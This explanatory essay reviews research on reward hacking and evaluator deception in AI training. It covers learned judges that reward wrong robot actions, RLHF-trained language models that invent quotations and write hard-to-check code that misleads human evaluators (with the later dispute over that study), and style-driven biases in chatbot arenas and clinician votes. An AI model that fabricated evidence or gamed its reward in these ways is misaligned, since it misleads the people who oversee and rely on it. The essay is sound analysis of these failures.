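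A further condition can narrow the possibilities. If the return is the sum of the rewards for each stage of an attempt, the new values must also be such a sum. Lang and colleagues call the changes that meet both conditions the "ambiguity". If the only such change is zero, the feedback determines the true return, apart from a constant, even though the evaluator never sees everything.

This happens in their second software example. When the log mentions only Python, the assistant may have stopped there or may have quietly installed the package as well. But the other possible logs are unambiguous, and from them together the designer can work out the value of installing Python alone. The designer can then calculate the only remaining unknown, the value of the quiet installation, from how the evaluator judges the unclear log. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log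 whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The designer can't learn from the feedback how much the evaluator minds the suppression in that case, so the feedback is compatible with values under which suppressing errors is best.

Designers are therefore better off when other observations reveal the value of the hidden parts. If a fault looks identical to success in every available view, as the hovering did, they need to add another view.

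### A measured parallel with a learned judge

More recent research provides the kind of numbers missing for the hand, although the judge is a trained model instead of a person. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that looks at eight frames of video and estimates whether the robot has done what it was told.

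Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%. It also raised the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's record of the middle drawer, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error. The reward model therefore seems to have caused the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

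In an ordinary test, Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. But most of the failures achieved little, which made them easy to recognise. When the robot had instead opened the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain that a behaviour can spread if it scores higher than the behaviours it replaces, even if it scores no higher than success. A robot that mostly fumbles can improve its score by opening either drawer, so both behaviours become more common. They used this rule to predict which of three arrangements of blocks would cause trouble in a stacking task. In the arrangement they picked, the robot stacked the wrong block in 20% of attempts before training and in 69% afterwards. This error did not become more common in the other two arrangements.

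The same rule suggests that a hovering robot could seem to be making progress. Suppose 10% of its early attempts are real grasps, 10% are hovers and 80% are obvious misses, and that training makes anything that looks like a grasp four times as likely relative to a miss. Real grasps and hovers each rise to 25%, and misses fall to 50%. A designer who measured only real grasps would see the success rate more than double and might not look for the hovering.

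In the drawer experiment, unlike the hand experiment, the wrong drawer was visible on camera, so a person who knew the instruction could have seen the mistake. Robometer had the relevant information and still scored the attempt inaccurately. The effect also appeared on a physical robot arm. In 120 trials per policy, the robot opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time before training and 24.2% of the time after training with Robometer, while its success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5%.

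## Wrong answers that convinced evaluators, and the dispute over why

A wrong written answer is harder to catch than a robot opening the wrong drawer, because people may accept it if the argument for it is good. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that people accepted a model's wrong answers much more often after it was trained with RLHF than before. In 2026, three other researchers went through the code for the reading tasks and found that, during training, the language model had seen only a fragment of each story and the reward model had seen none of it.

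### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The ground-truth reward, R\*, is whether an answer is correct. The human reward, R^human, is whether a person with limited time judges it correct. The training reward, R^train, is an automatic score, such as a reward model's, that stands in for human judgment. Developers want a high R\*, but they train on R^train and usually check the result with R^human.

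If people fall for confident rhetoric, a policy trained on a model of their judgments will tend to produce more of it. This rhetoric may not work on people, though, because the policy learns only from the model's scores. Many tricks that raise an automatic score look absurd to a reader. For example, one summarising model scored well on a standard measure even though its summaries were barely readable. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a policy trained this way would fool people too.

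Wen and colleagues call this effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for unintended. Earlier researchers had told models to deceive, or trained them on rewards designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues say they followed a standard procedure and did nothing to steer the model towards misleading anyone. The later dispute is mostly about that claim.

### The tasks and the evaluators

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection based on passages averaging some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model, Meta's open Llama-2-7B, had to pick an option and argue for it. The researchers first trained it to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier study.

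They then ran RLHF with two reward models. They trained a general one on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two chatbots and pick the better answer. They trained a task-specific one on 8,525 human judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions. These judgments came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024).

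The programming problems came from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed them all. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human judgments to fit a reward model, so they wrote a formula instead. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The formula therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests, and 0 otherwise.

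This formula correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more strongly than the verdicts correlated with actual correctness (0.49). But the programming model was not trained on people's choices. If it learned to exploit its reward, this was specification gaming of a written formula, although one that imitated how people check code.

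For the reading tasks, the researchers hired 45 people through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They dropped 10 after a practice round, especially people who blindly agreed with the model. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students and dropped those who cheated or tested carelessly. The results therefore come from people who had already shown some care.

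Evaluators on the reading task saw the passage, the question, both answer options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. Evaluators on the programming task had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs. No evaluator knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

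Evaluators on the reading task earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 otherwise. Those on the programming task earned $9 for being right with full confidence, $4 for being right with 75% confidence, $2 for being unsure, and $2 or $1 for being wrong. A programming evaluator with an even chance of being right would earn $5 on average by claiming full confidence but only $2 by saying they were unsure, so Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence figures as probabilities. The payment scheme was the same for both models, so it's unlikely to explain a difference between them.

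The time limit mattered more. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In three minutes, evaluators could look for a quotation or skim a few paragraphs, but they couldn't read the whole story.

### More approval, mostly for wrong answers

RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three setups, but approval rose in all of them.

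| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators who made more errors after RLHF | 76% | 71% | 90% |
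| p-value for the increase in errors | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. There were about 100 such questions in each setup. The increases range from 18 to 24 percentage points. If each output received one judgment, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points. The programming result is less certain than the others because it depends on only ten people.

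The changes in approval and error can be combined to show where the extra approval went. An approved output is either right or wrong, and an error means approving a wrong output or rejecting a right one. If the share of right outputs stays the same, every right output that loses approval adds one error, so right outputs cancel out when the two changes are added and wrong ones count twice. Half the sum is therefore the increase in outputs that were both wrong and approved:

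- general reward model: (9.4 + 7.4) / 2 = 8.4 points
- task-specific reward model: (6.0 + 15.6) / 2 = 10.8 points
- programming: (14.3 + 14.4) / 2 = about 14.4 points.

Nearly all the extra approval in the general and programming setups went to wrong outputs. With the task-specific reward model, approval of right answers also fell by almost 5 points. The arguments in that setup seem to have made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, which is worse than making all answers slightly more convincing.

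Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's answers as into checking the other model's. Reading evaluators used their full three minutes with both models, so their times don't show whether they would have caught more errors with ten minutes. Programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

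Wen and colleagues also trained models with ground truth as the reward and had people judge their outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. The arguments for answers to the reading questions were generally unconvincing and left many evaluators unsure. Evidently, the persuasiveness of wrong answers depends heavily on the choice of reward, not on reinforcement learning alone.

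### How the wrong answers convinced people

One question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both before and after RLHF, the model wrongly answered that publishers would end up with more money. Before RLHF, it argued loosely that publishers would save on costs. Afterwards, it made up quotations, supposedly from economic studies, that put the benefits in the billions. The evaluator agreed with this answer, writing that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

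The model had also invented evidence before RLHF, but evaluators often found those earlier inventions irrelevant or nonsensical. At other times it quoted real lines selectively. When asked about beings called Belphins in a science fiction story, the model wrongly answered, both before and after training, that they were an alien race. One evaluator noticed that the original model's quotation did not support this, but another accepted the lines the trained model had picked. Invented evidence and selective quotations are harder to catch when evaluators only have time to check whether a quotation sounds right.

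The trained model's arguments were also more coherent. The original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which gave evaluators an easy reason to reject its answer. After training, it defended the wrong option throughout, and its reasoning errors became less obvious. Wen and colleagues illustrate these patterns with examples and evaluators' comments but don't count how often each occurred, so we can't say how much of the increase in false positives came from invented evidence and how much from more coherent writing.

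In programming, the original model's faulty programs typically failed the evaluator's first test, while the trained model's could pass all three to five tests the evaluator wrote. In one case, an evaluator rejected the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and accepted the trained model's, which passed only 26.8%. The rejected program had a visible mistake in a separate, clearly written function. The accepted one had loops and conditions that were hard to follow, so the evaluator tried some tests, and it passed them all.

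Wrong programs from the trained model generally had fewer helper functions, which are short named blocks of code that do one job, and more complicated branching. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict people's tests. But the fact that training rewarded the model for passing easy tests, the kind evaluators wrote, is enough to explain most of this.

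Evaluators in the programming task were therefore closer to missing a fault than to being persuaded. They could see the whole program but learned how it behaved only on the few inputs they tried. In the reading tasks, the argument itself led people to the wrong conclusion.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. A similar probe had been almost perfect at recognising bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when it received a trigger. On the model trained with RLHF, Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing. They conclude that unintended misleading may differ from the kind researchers build on purpose. There may also have been nothing for the probe to detect, since a program can pass easy tests and fail hard ones without anything in the network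 marking it as wrong.

### The story that the reward model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally wanted to build on the experiment. They reran the reading task with the general reward model and got a similar result, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But each of their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A for some models and B for others. The model that Wen and colleagues had released as their starting point already chose B 88.5% of the time.

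This made them suspicious, so they looked for the cause in the code. During RLHF, the program cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, although Llama 2 could handle 4,096. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened versions and asked whether the short one still contained enough information to answer the question. In about 86–88% of the examples, it did not. This is a model's estimate, but GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full story, so it was probably a competent judge.

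The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but no part of the story. So for most questions, the policy could be right only by luck, and the reward model couldn't check whether the answer was right. The policy could still learn to write arguments that sounded right.

This is another case of partial observability, and the reward model is in the same position as the people who watched the robot hand through one camera. A judge without the story cannot tell a real quotation from an invented one. Invented quotations are easier to produce because they can contain anything that supports the chosen option, not just what is in the text. Selection by such a judge will therefore tend to favour invention, even if the judge is careful and is not swayed by rhetoric.

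The human evaluators had the passage, though only briefly, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these limits. An appendix lists the inputs to the reward model and the policy, which don't include the passage, but the paper doesn't point this out. Readers would naturally assume that a model trained on reading comprehension received the passage.

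However, accuracy improved in Wen and colleagues' run on ground truth. If that run used the same shortened stories, their openings or the wording of the options must have given the policy at least a few useful clues.

### The rerun with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the reward model the whole story. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which could take in longer texts. They also prompted the policy to reason before answering rather than after, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. The new instructions explained the labels that marked quotations matching the story word for word, and said not to trust any other quotations. To separate the effect of full story access from the effects of the other changes, they also ran the new model and prompts with the old restrictions on access.

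| Run, with the general reward model | What the policy read | What the reward model read | Accuracy before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Llama 2 | First 482 tokens | No story | About 52% → about 50% |
| Rerun, Llama 3.1 and new prompts | Full story | Full story | 49% → 72% |
| Rerun with the old restrictions | Shortened story | No story | Stayed close to chance |

With only two options, guessing gives 50%, so 72% is a real improvement. Some of the gain might come from the format, since accuracy on the training curve starts at 36%, below chance, and some early responses ran out of space before reaching an answer. But learning to finish an answer wouldn't raise accuracy far above 50%. The comparison between the two reruns is the most informative part, because the model and the general approach stayed the same and access to the story determined whether the model learned the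 task.

The rerun with the old restrictions is harder to interpret. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, and by this definition it had disappeared before they restored the stories. Something about the newer model or the new prompts had removed it. This fits poorly with their claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for the original reward hacking. They didn't test the model and the prompts separately, and argue that a result that depends on either would be fragile anyway.

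Their definition is also narrower than what Wen and colleagues set out to show, because people can be misled even when accuracy doesn't fall. If a model stays at chance while its arguments become more convincing, approval rises without any gain in correctness, as it did in the original experiment. The restricted rerun might still have produced such arguments, but nobody asked people to judge them.

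Nobody asked people to judge the outputs of the successful rerun either. Chandna and colleagues reason that a policy must exploit its reward model before it can exploit people in the same way, so preventing the first should prevent the second. That is plausible for the average answer, but the false positive rate concerns only wrong answers. The rerun still got 28% of the questions wrong, and those answers could have become easier or harder to catch.

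Even if the wrong answers had become as convincing as in the original experiment, people would have approved fewer of them overall. With 28% of answers wrong and 70.2% of those accepted, about 20% of all answers would be wrong and approved. Before RLHF in the original experiment, the figure was about 22%, because 48% of answers were wrong and evaluators accepted 46.7% of those. A more accurate model can therefore be safer overall while its remaining errors are more dangerous, but only a new study with human evaluators could show whether this happened.

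Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups because they had a small academic budget and each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, since it also worked without the story.

Chandna and colleagues are more cautious about programming. The code cut off the problem description in roughly 30–35% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. This could have encouraged dense programs, which would help explain why the trained model's programs were hard to read even though the reward did not favour unreadable code. But most problem descriptions were complete, and the researchers say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect. They did not rerun this training.

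### The reply

Wen and colleagues answer that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They call the experiment a model organism, a system built to display a fault so that researchers can study it. They did not tell the model to deceive, train it on examples of deception or explicitly reward it for deceiving people. They argue that flawed rewards are normal, so a flawed reward doesn't make the resulting behaviour intended.

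They defend the shortened stories on practical grounds. Popular reinforcement learning software often cuts off long inputs, and many companies can't afford to train on long texts, though the leading laboratories may be able to. They left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate people who have no time to check a long source, and they point out that judges in earlier experiments had not seen the story either.

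One of those experiments was in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), and the other was by Khan and colleagues. In both, judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, but their advisers had the full text and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. In Wen and colleagues' training, the policy had mostly not read the story and the reward model had no way to check a quotation. The precedents support withholding the story from a judge, but not from the policy as well.

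The defence works better for the task-specific reward model than for the general one. The task-specific model was trained on judgments from people who hadn't read the stories, so judging without the story put it in a similar position to theirs, apart from the checked quotations. The general model was trained on votes from people who had written their own questions and presumably knew what they were asking about. When it judged answers about a story it hadn't seen, it was in a situation those voters had rarely faced.

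Real evaluators are often short of time and information, so it is reasonable to study a reward model with limited information. But the experiment's original appeal was that the effect emerged from standard practice, and a deliberately weakened reward model is not standard. Wen and colleagues now call intention a spectrum and accept that people may disagree about where their setup falls on it.

### What is left of the result

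Chandna and colleagues question how the models were trained, not how people judged the outputs, so the human measurements still hold. Evaluators who had the passage and were paid more for correct judgments accepted many more wrong answers from models trained on a poor stand-in for human judgment. The experiment is good evidence that habits a model learns from a poor judge can also mislead people who took no part in its training.

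We can't tell from the experiment how large the effect would be in a well-built system. The reading tasks removed most of the policy's opportunity to earn reward by being right, which probably inflated the result. The programming figures are less affected, but they come from ten evaluators and a formula. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback.

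In other experiments, the policy knew the facts. Khan and colleagues gave a model the full story and assigned it one of two answers to defend, the wrong one half of the time. They had it write several arguments and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. The more arguments they had to choose from, the less accurate the AI judge became, because persuasiveness improved more for wrong answers than for right ones. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model to persuade a judge in this way, with no opponent, and the judge did not become more accurate as the model's skill grew.

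These models had to defend whichever side they were given. Michael and colleagues call this a worst case of RLHF, because an ordinary chatbot is free to give the right answer. Wen and colleagues' policy was also free to choose its answer, but it had only a tenth of the story, so it was usually in much the same position as an adviser assigned a side at random.

A more recent experiment removes both limitations. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini policy on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The policy saw the whole problem and could give any answer, and the judge saw the problem and the complete solution. The policy's accuracy rose to a peak of about 73%, then declined while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less and less accurate. When the rewards came from an answer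 checker instead, the policy's accuracy peaked at about 77%.

Here the judge had all the information but lacked the ability to use it, since it could solve only about 67% of the problems itself. This result supports Wen and colleagues' general claim better than their own reading tasks do, although it involved no people. It also suggests that giving the reward model the full story, as Chandna and colleagues did, would be enough only for questions the model can answer.

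The evidence on human evaluators from outside RLHF is weaker than it first appears. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. The participants were divided into groups of 25 and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. One group saw only the answers, and another also saw an explanation arguing that each answer was correct.

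Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade without informing, but their figures support a weaker claim. People accepted 75% of the right answers with the explanation and 61% without it. The reported accuracy implies that acceptance of wrong answers rose from about 53% to 58%, but with roughly 100 judgments in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues measured increases four or five times as large, but they studied models trained to raise a score, and these explanations did not come from such models.

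## Votes and thumbs-up from chatbot users

Wen and colleagues could check their evaluators' judgments against an answer key, but much of the feedback on chatbots comes without one. On Chatbot Arena, a website whose votes were used to train one of their reward models, nobody checks whether the winning answer is correct. The site opened in 2023 and soon became the best-known ranking of chatbots, which gave companies a commercial reason to please its voters.

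### From votes to a ranking

A visitor types a question and gets answers from two unnamed models, side by side. The site names the models only after the visitor picks an answer or declares a tie. The arena fits the Bradley–Terry rule to all the votes, giving each model a single strength, β, instead of scoring each answer.

The site publishes these strengths on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of their battles, not counting ties, and one that leads by 17 points should win 52%.

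The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists three assumptions it relies on. The recorded battles must be a fair sample, a chain of battles must link every model to every other, and if model A beats B and B beats C, A must also tend to beat C. None of these conditions concerns the quality of the answers. If voters favour long answers, a model that writes at length will get a high β.

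### Taking style out of the ranking

In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group that started the arena, tried to separate the effect of style from the rest of a model's strength. It added the differences in style between the two answers to the difference in strength, β_A − β_B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …))).

Each z is the difference in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and each γ is the weight that voters seem to give it. For length, the program starts from

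(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B).

This makes 20 extra tokens count for more in a short answer. The ratio is about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The program then rescales the ratios so that a z of 1 is one standard deviation. It estimates all the βs and γs together, and the βs show how the models would rank if their answers had the same style.

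In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by the arena's organisers (by then called LMArena), added emojis and tone to the analysis. A Gemini model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive.

| Feature | Weight, 2024 | Weight, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Number of emojis | – | −0.004 |
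| Very positive tone | – | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | – | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | – | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | – | −0.003 |

Length has by far the largest weight in the table, at 0.249. Between two equally strong models, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has a 56% chance of winning, equivalent to a rating lead of about 43 points. When LMSYS left length out of the analysis, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

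The adjustment changed the 2024 ranking considerably. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. First place did not change, but Grok-2 fell from a tie for 2nd place to 5th.

LMSYS warns that its style-control analysis is observational. A model may write a longer answer because it explains its reasoning, and voters may like the explanation rather than the length. In that case, style control takes away credit the model deserves. Style control also corrects only the ranking, so a company that trains a reward model on the raw votes will still reward length.

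Tone has a smaller effect. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These rates do not adjust for which models tend to use which tone. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena, as the organisation now calls itself, thinks this comes from requests such as "Roast me".

Emojis are among the most eye-catching things a chatbot can put in an answer, but their number had almost no effect on votes once the analysis included tone. Since voters have to read an answer for its tone to affect them, this suggests that cheerful answers won because voters liked them, not because they stood out on the screen. The evidence is imperfect, since the emojis were in the text given to the Gemini model, which may have counted them as signs of a cheerful tone.

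### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

Also in April 2025, Meta released an open model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an arena score of 1417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the programmer Simon Willison first reported this as the model's rank, then added a correction saying that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the one Meta had released.

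In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The model's answers in these battles were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to the technology news site The Decoder (2025). Meta's released version later entered the arena and ranked 32nd.

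Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the arena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental". LMArena then tightened its rules. According to The Decoder, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

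Meta has not published how it tuned the experimental version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap between 2nd and 32nd place came from style. Some of it probably did, because the experimental version dropped in LMArena's ranking once the analysis adjusted for length, formatting and tone. The case shows that a company can do well in a ranking based on people's votes without offering its users the model those voters liked.

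### Choosing the best of many entries

The arena also let companies test unreleased models under false names and publish only the results they wanted. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such models from Meta in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes in the arena.

They object that each score is an estimate with some luck in it, so the highest of several scores will tend to be too high. They tested this by entering the same small model twice without telling the arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

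Arena answered that the first two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct but doesn't refute the objection that a company can pick the luckier result. The margins imply a standard error of about 11 points. With that error, the highest of 27 scores for identical models would on average be about 22 points too high, enough to predict 53% of the votes against an equally good model.

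The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. For companies that test more than ten versions at once, Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model receives 2,000 votes after its release.

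New votes remove the luck, but not the other advantage of testing many versions. If one version really appeals more to arena voters, perhaps because it writes longer answers, it will keep its higher score indefinitely. Arena regards such testing as a service because it helps companies find their best models. Choosing among 27 versions by votes is a small-scale form of selective breeding, and it finds the best model only to the extent that votes measure quality.

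Companies can also train on the questions and votes they collect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. But Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. The result therefore shows that a model can adapt to arena-style questions, but not that human voters would prefer it.

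### A public arena in French

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar site run by the French government. The site opened in October 2024 and had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. About 89% of the questions were in French, a language that is rare in other public collections of votes. Users do not need an account and are not paid. They can vote on the whole conversation or react to single messages, and the site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry rule.

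After the vote, the site names the models and shows an estimate of the energy each one used, based partly on the length of its answers. This can't affect the vote just cast, but regular users might learn to see long answers as wasteful.

Termignon and colleagues call the ranking indicative, because it depends on who chooses to take part and what they ask. Schools and universities use the site heavily, and science and education account for nearly a third of the topics. The government publishes the conversations and votes, except the roughly 5% of conversations in which a filter finds personal data. Other researchers can use this data to check whether French voters favour length and formatting as much as the arena's mostly English-speaking voters.

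### Expert voters and safe answers

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,804 blind votes by more than 736 clinicians in 28 countries on answers to medical questions. The clinicians also rated answers for qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness on a scale from −2 to +2, where a negative score meant a clinically significant problem.

The most popular of the models, GPT-OSS 120B, had a harmlessness problem in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second most popular, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Winning answers were also longer than losing ones.

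Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. They report a correlation of −0.61 between the models' popularity ranks and their harmlessness failures, which would mean that popular models failed more. However, the scores and failure rates they list for twelve models show almost no correlation (about −0.06). The models also faced different cases. Some had to read heart traces from images, a task on which about 90% of answers had a serious problem, while others received only text. The comparison between models is therefore weak evidence for or against their conclusion.

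The individual votes are more informative because both answers in a pair respond to the same case. For 5,168 pairs, the researchers could compare each clinician's vote with that clinician's own ratings.

| Rating of the preferred answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the other answer's | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

When clinicians rated one answer as less harmful than the other, they preferred it 93% of the time. But they gave both answers the same harmlessness rating in 42% of pairs. Something else must have decided those votes, so they carry no information about safety.

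Elhassan and colleagues examined which features of the answers predicted the votes. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted them slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.588 compared with 0.551 on a measure of fit where higher is better), and all the features together scored 0.731. They call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features, but completeness is more than that in medicine, where an answer that leaves out a warning sign may be dangerous.

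The ratings are not an independent ground truth either. A clinician who liked an answer may have rated it safer for that reason, which would make votes and safety seem more closely related than they are. An answer that persuaded the clinician of something false would have received both the vote and a high accuracy rating.

### What people say they value

People may choose longer answers because they want them, or because length sways them without their knowing it. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used data from late 2023 to compare what 1,396 people said they valued in a chatbot with how they rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Participants first scored the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. They then asked their own questions and rated up to four answers to each on a scale from 1 to 100.

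Answer length had the strongest link with the ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after adjusting for which model wrote them and for other features of the text. Relevance to the question added 3.69 points, lists and headings added 1.93, and refusals and disclaimers subtracted 2.14. Phrases expressing caution made no difference, although people had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

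Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who cared more about a quality also rewarded it more. They found no reliable relationship when they measured the qualities by features of the text, such as the density of names and numbers for factuality. But when they measured a model's qualities by other participants' judgments, such as how factual those participants had found it, people who gave a quality a high priority gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong in it.

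People seem to reward answers they perceive as factual, and they perceive longer answers as more factual. This counts against the simplest explanation, that they claim to want facts but really reward length. The answers in the study were short, with a median of 57 words, so the longer ones may often have contained more facts, but Chen and colleagues had no ground truth to check this. If the longer answers were no more accurate, length misled people about a quality they sincerely valued, which is closer to persuasion than to a preference for long answers.

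Participants whose comments in other conversations asked for more concise answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the researchers counted only comments made beforehand. The researchers' program found requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and requests for longer ones from 24%.

### Evaluators' biases and reward models' biases

Some sets of human choices show little preference for length. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, analysed a public collection of about 169,000 comparisons from Anthropic, first described in 2022. The chosen answers were on average only 2.87 words longer than the rejected ones.

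A small average doesn't rule out a preference for length in part of the data. Anthropic's collection covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, and people may prefer long answers to ordinary questions but short refusals to dangerous ones, so these preferences could cancel out. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that people always favor longer answers. It also raises the possibility that some of the wordiness of trained chatbots comes from the reward model.

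Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, more full of jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then had it rewrite each altered answer to undo the change, so that both versions in a pair had been through the same process. For each of the five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four reward models and three chatbots judged the same pairs.

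On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36). The models' preferences differed from the majority human choice in 39.4% of cases. Disagreement was greatest for jargon and vagueness, where it exceeded 50% for the reward models. Reward models and people mostly agreed on lists, so the preference for lists seems to come from people. People chose the flattering version about 50% of the time and reward models favoured it about as often, but chatbots acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time.

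The preference for longer answers in the arena is compatible with the dislike of padding in this experiment. Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened answers with redundant phrases, while naturally longer answers may say more. People may reward length when it adds content, and a reward model may then learn to reward length even when it adds no content.

The experiment suggests a general way to find the source of a bias. Designers can make pairs of answers that differ in one feature and show them to the reward model and to the people who supplied its training data. If the model's preference matches the people's in direction and strength, the bias comes from the people. If the model's preference is stronger, the model has added to the bias. Judging whether the people's own preference is a mistake also requires ground truth or a decision about what the system is for.

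Bharadwaj and colleagues could not fully follow this procedure. The people who judged the altered pairs were not the people whose choices trained the reward models, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap.

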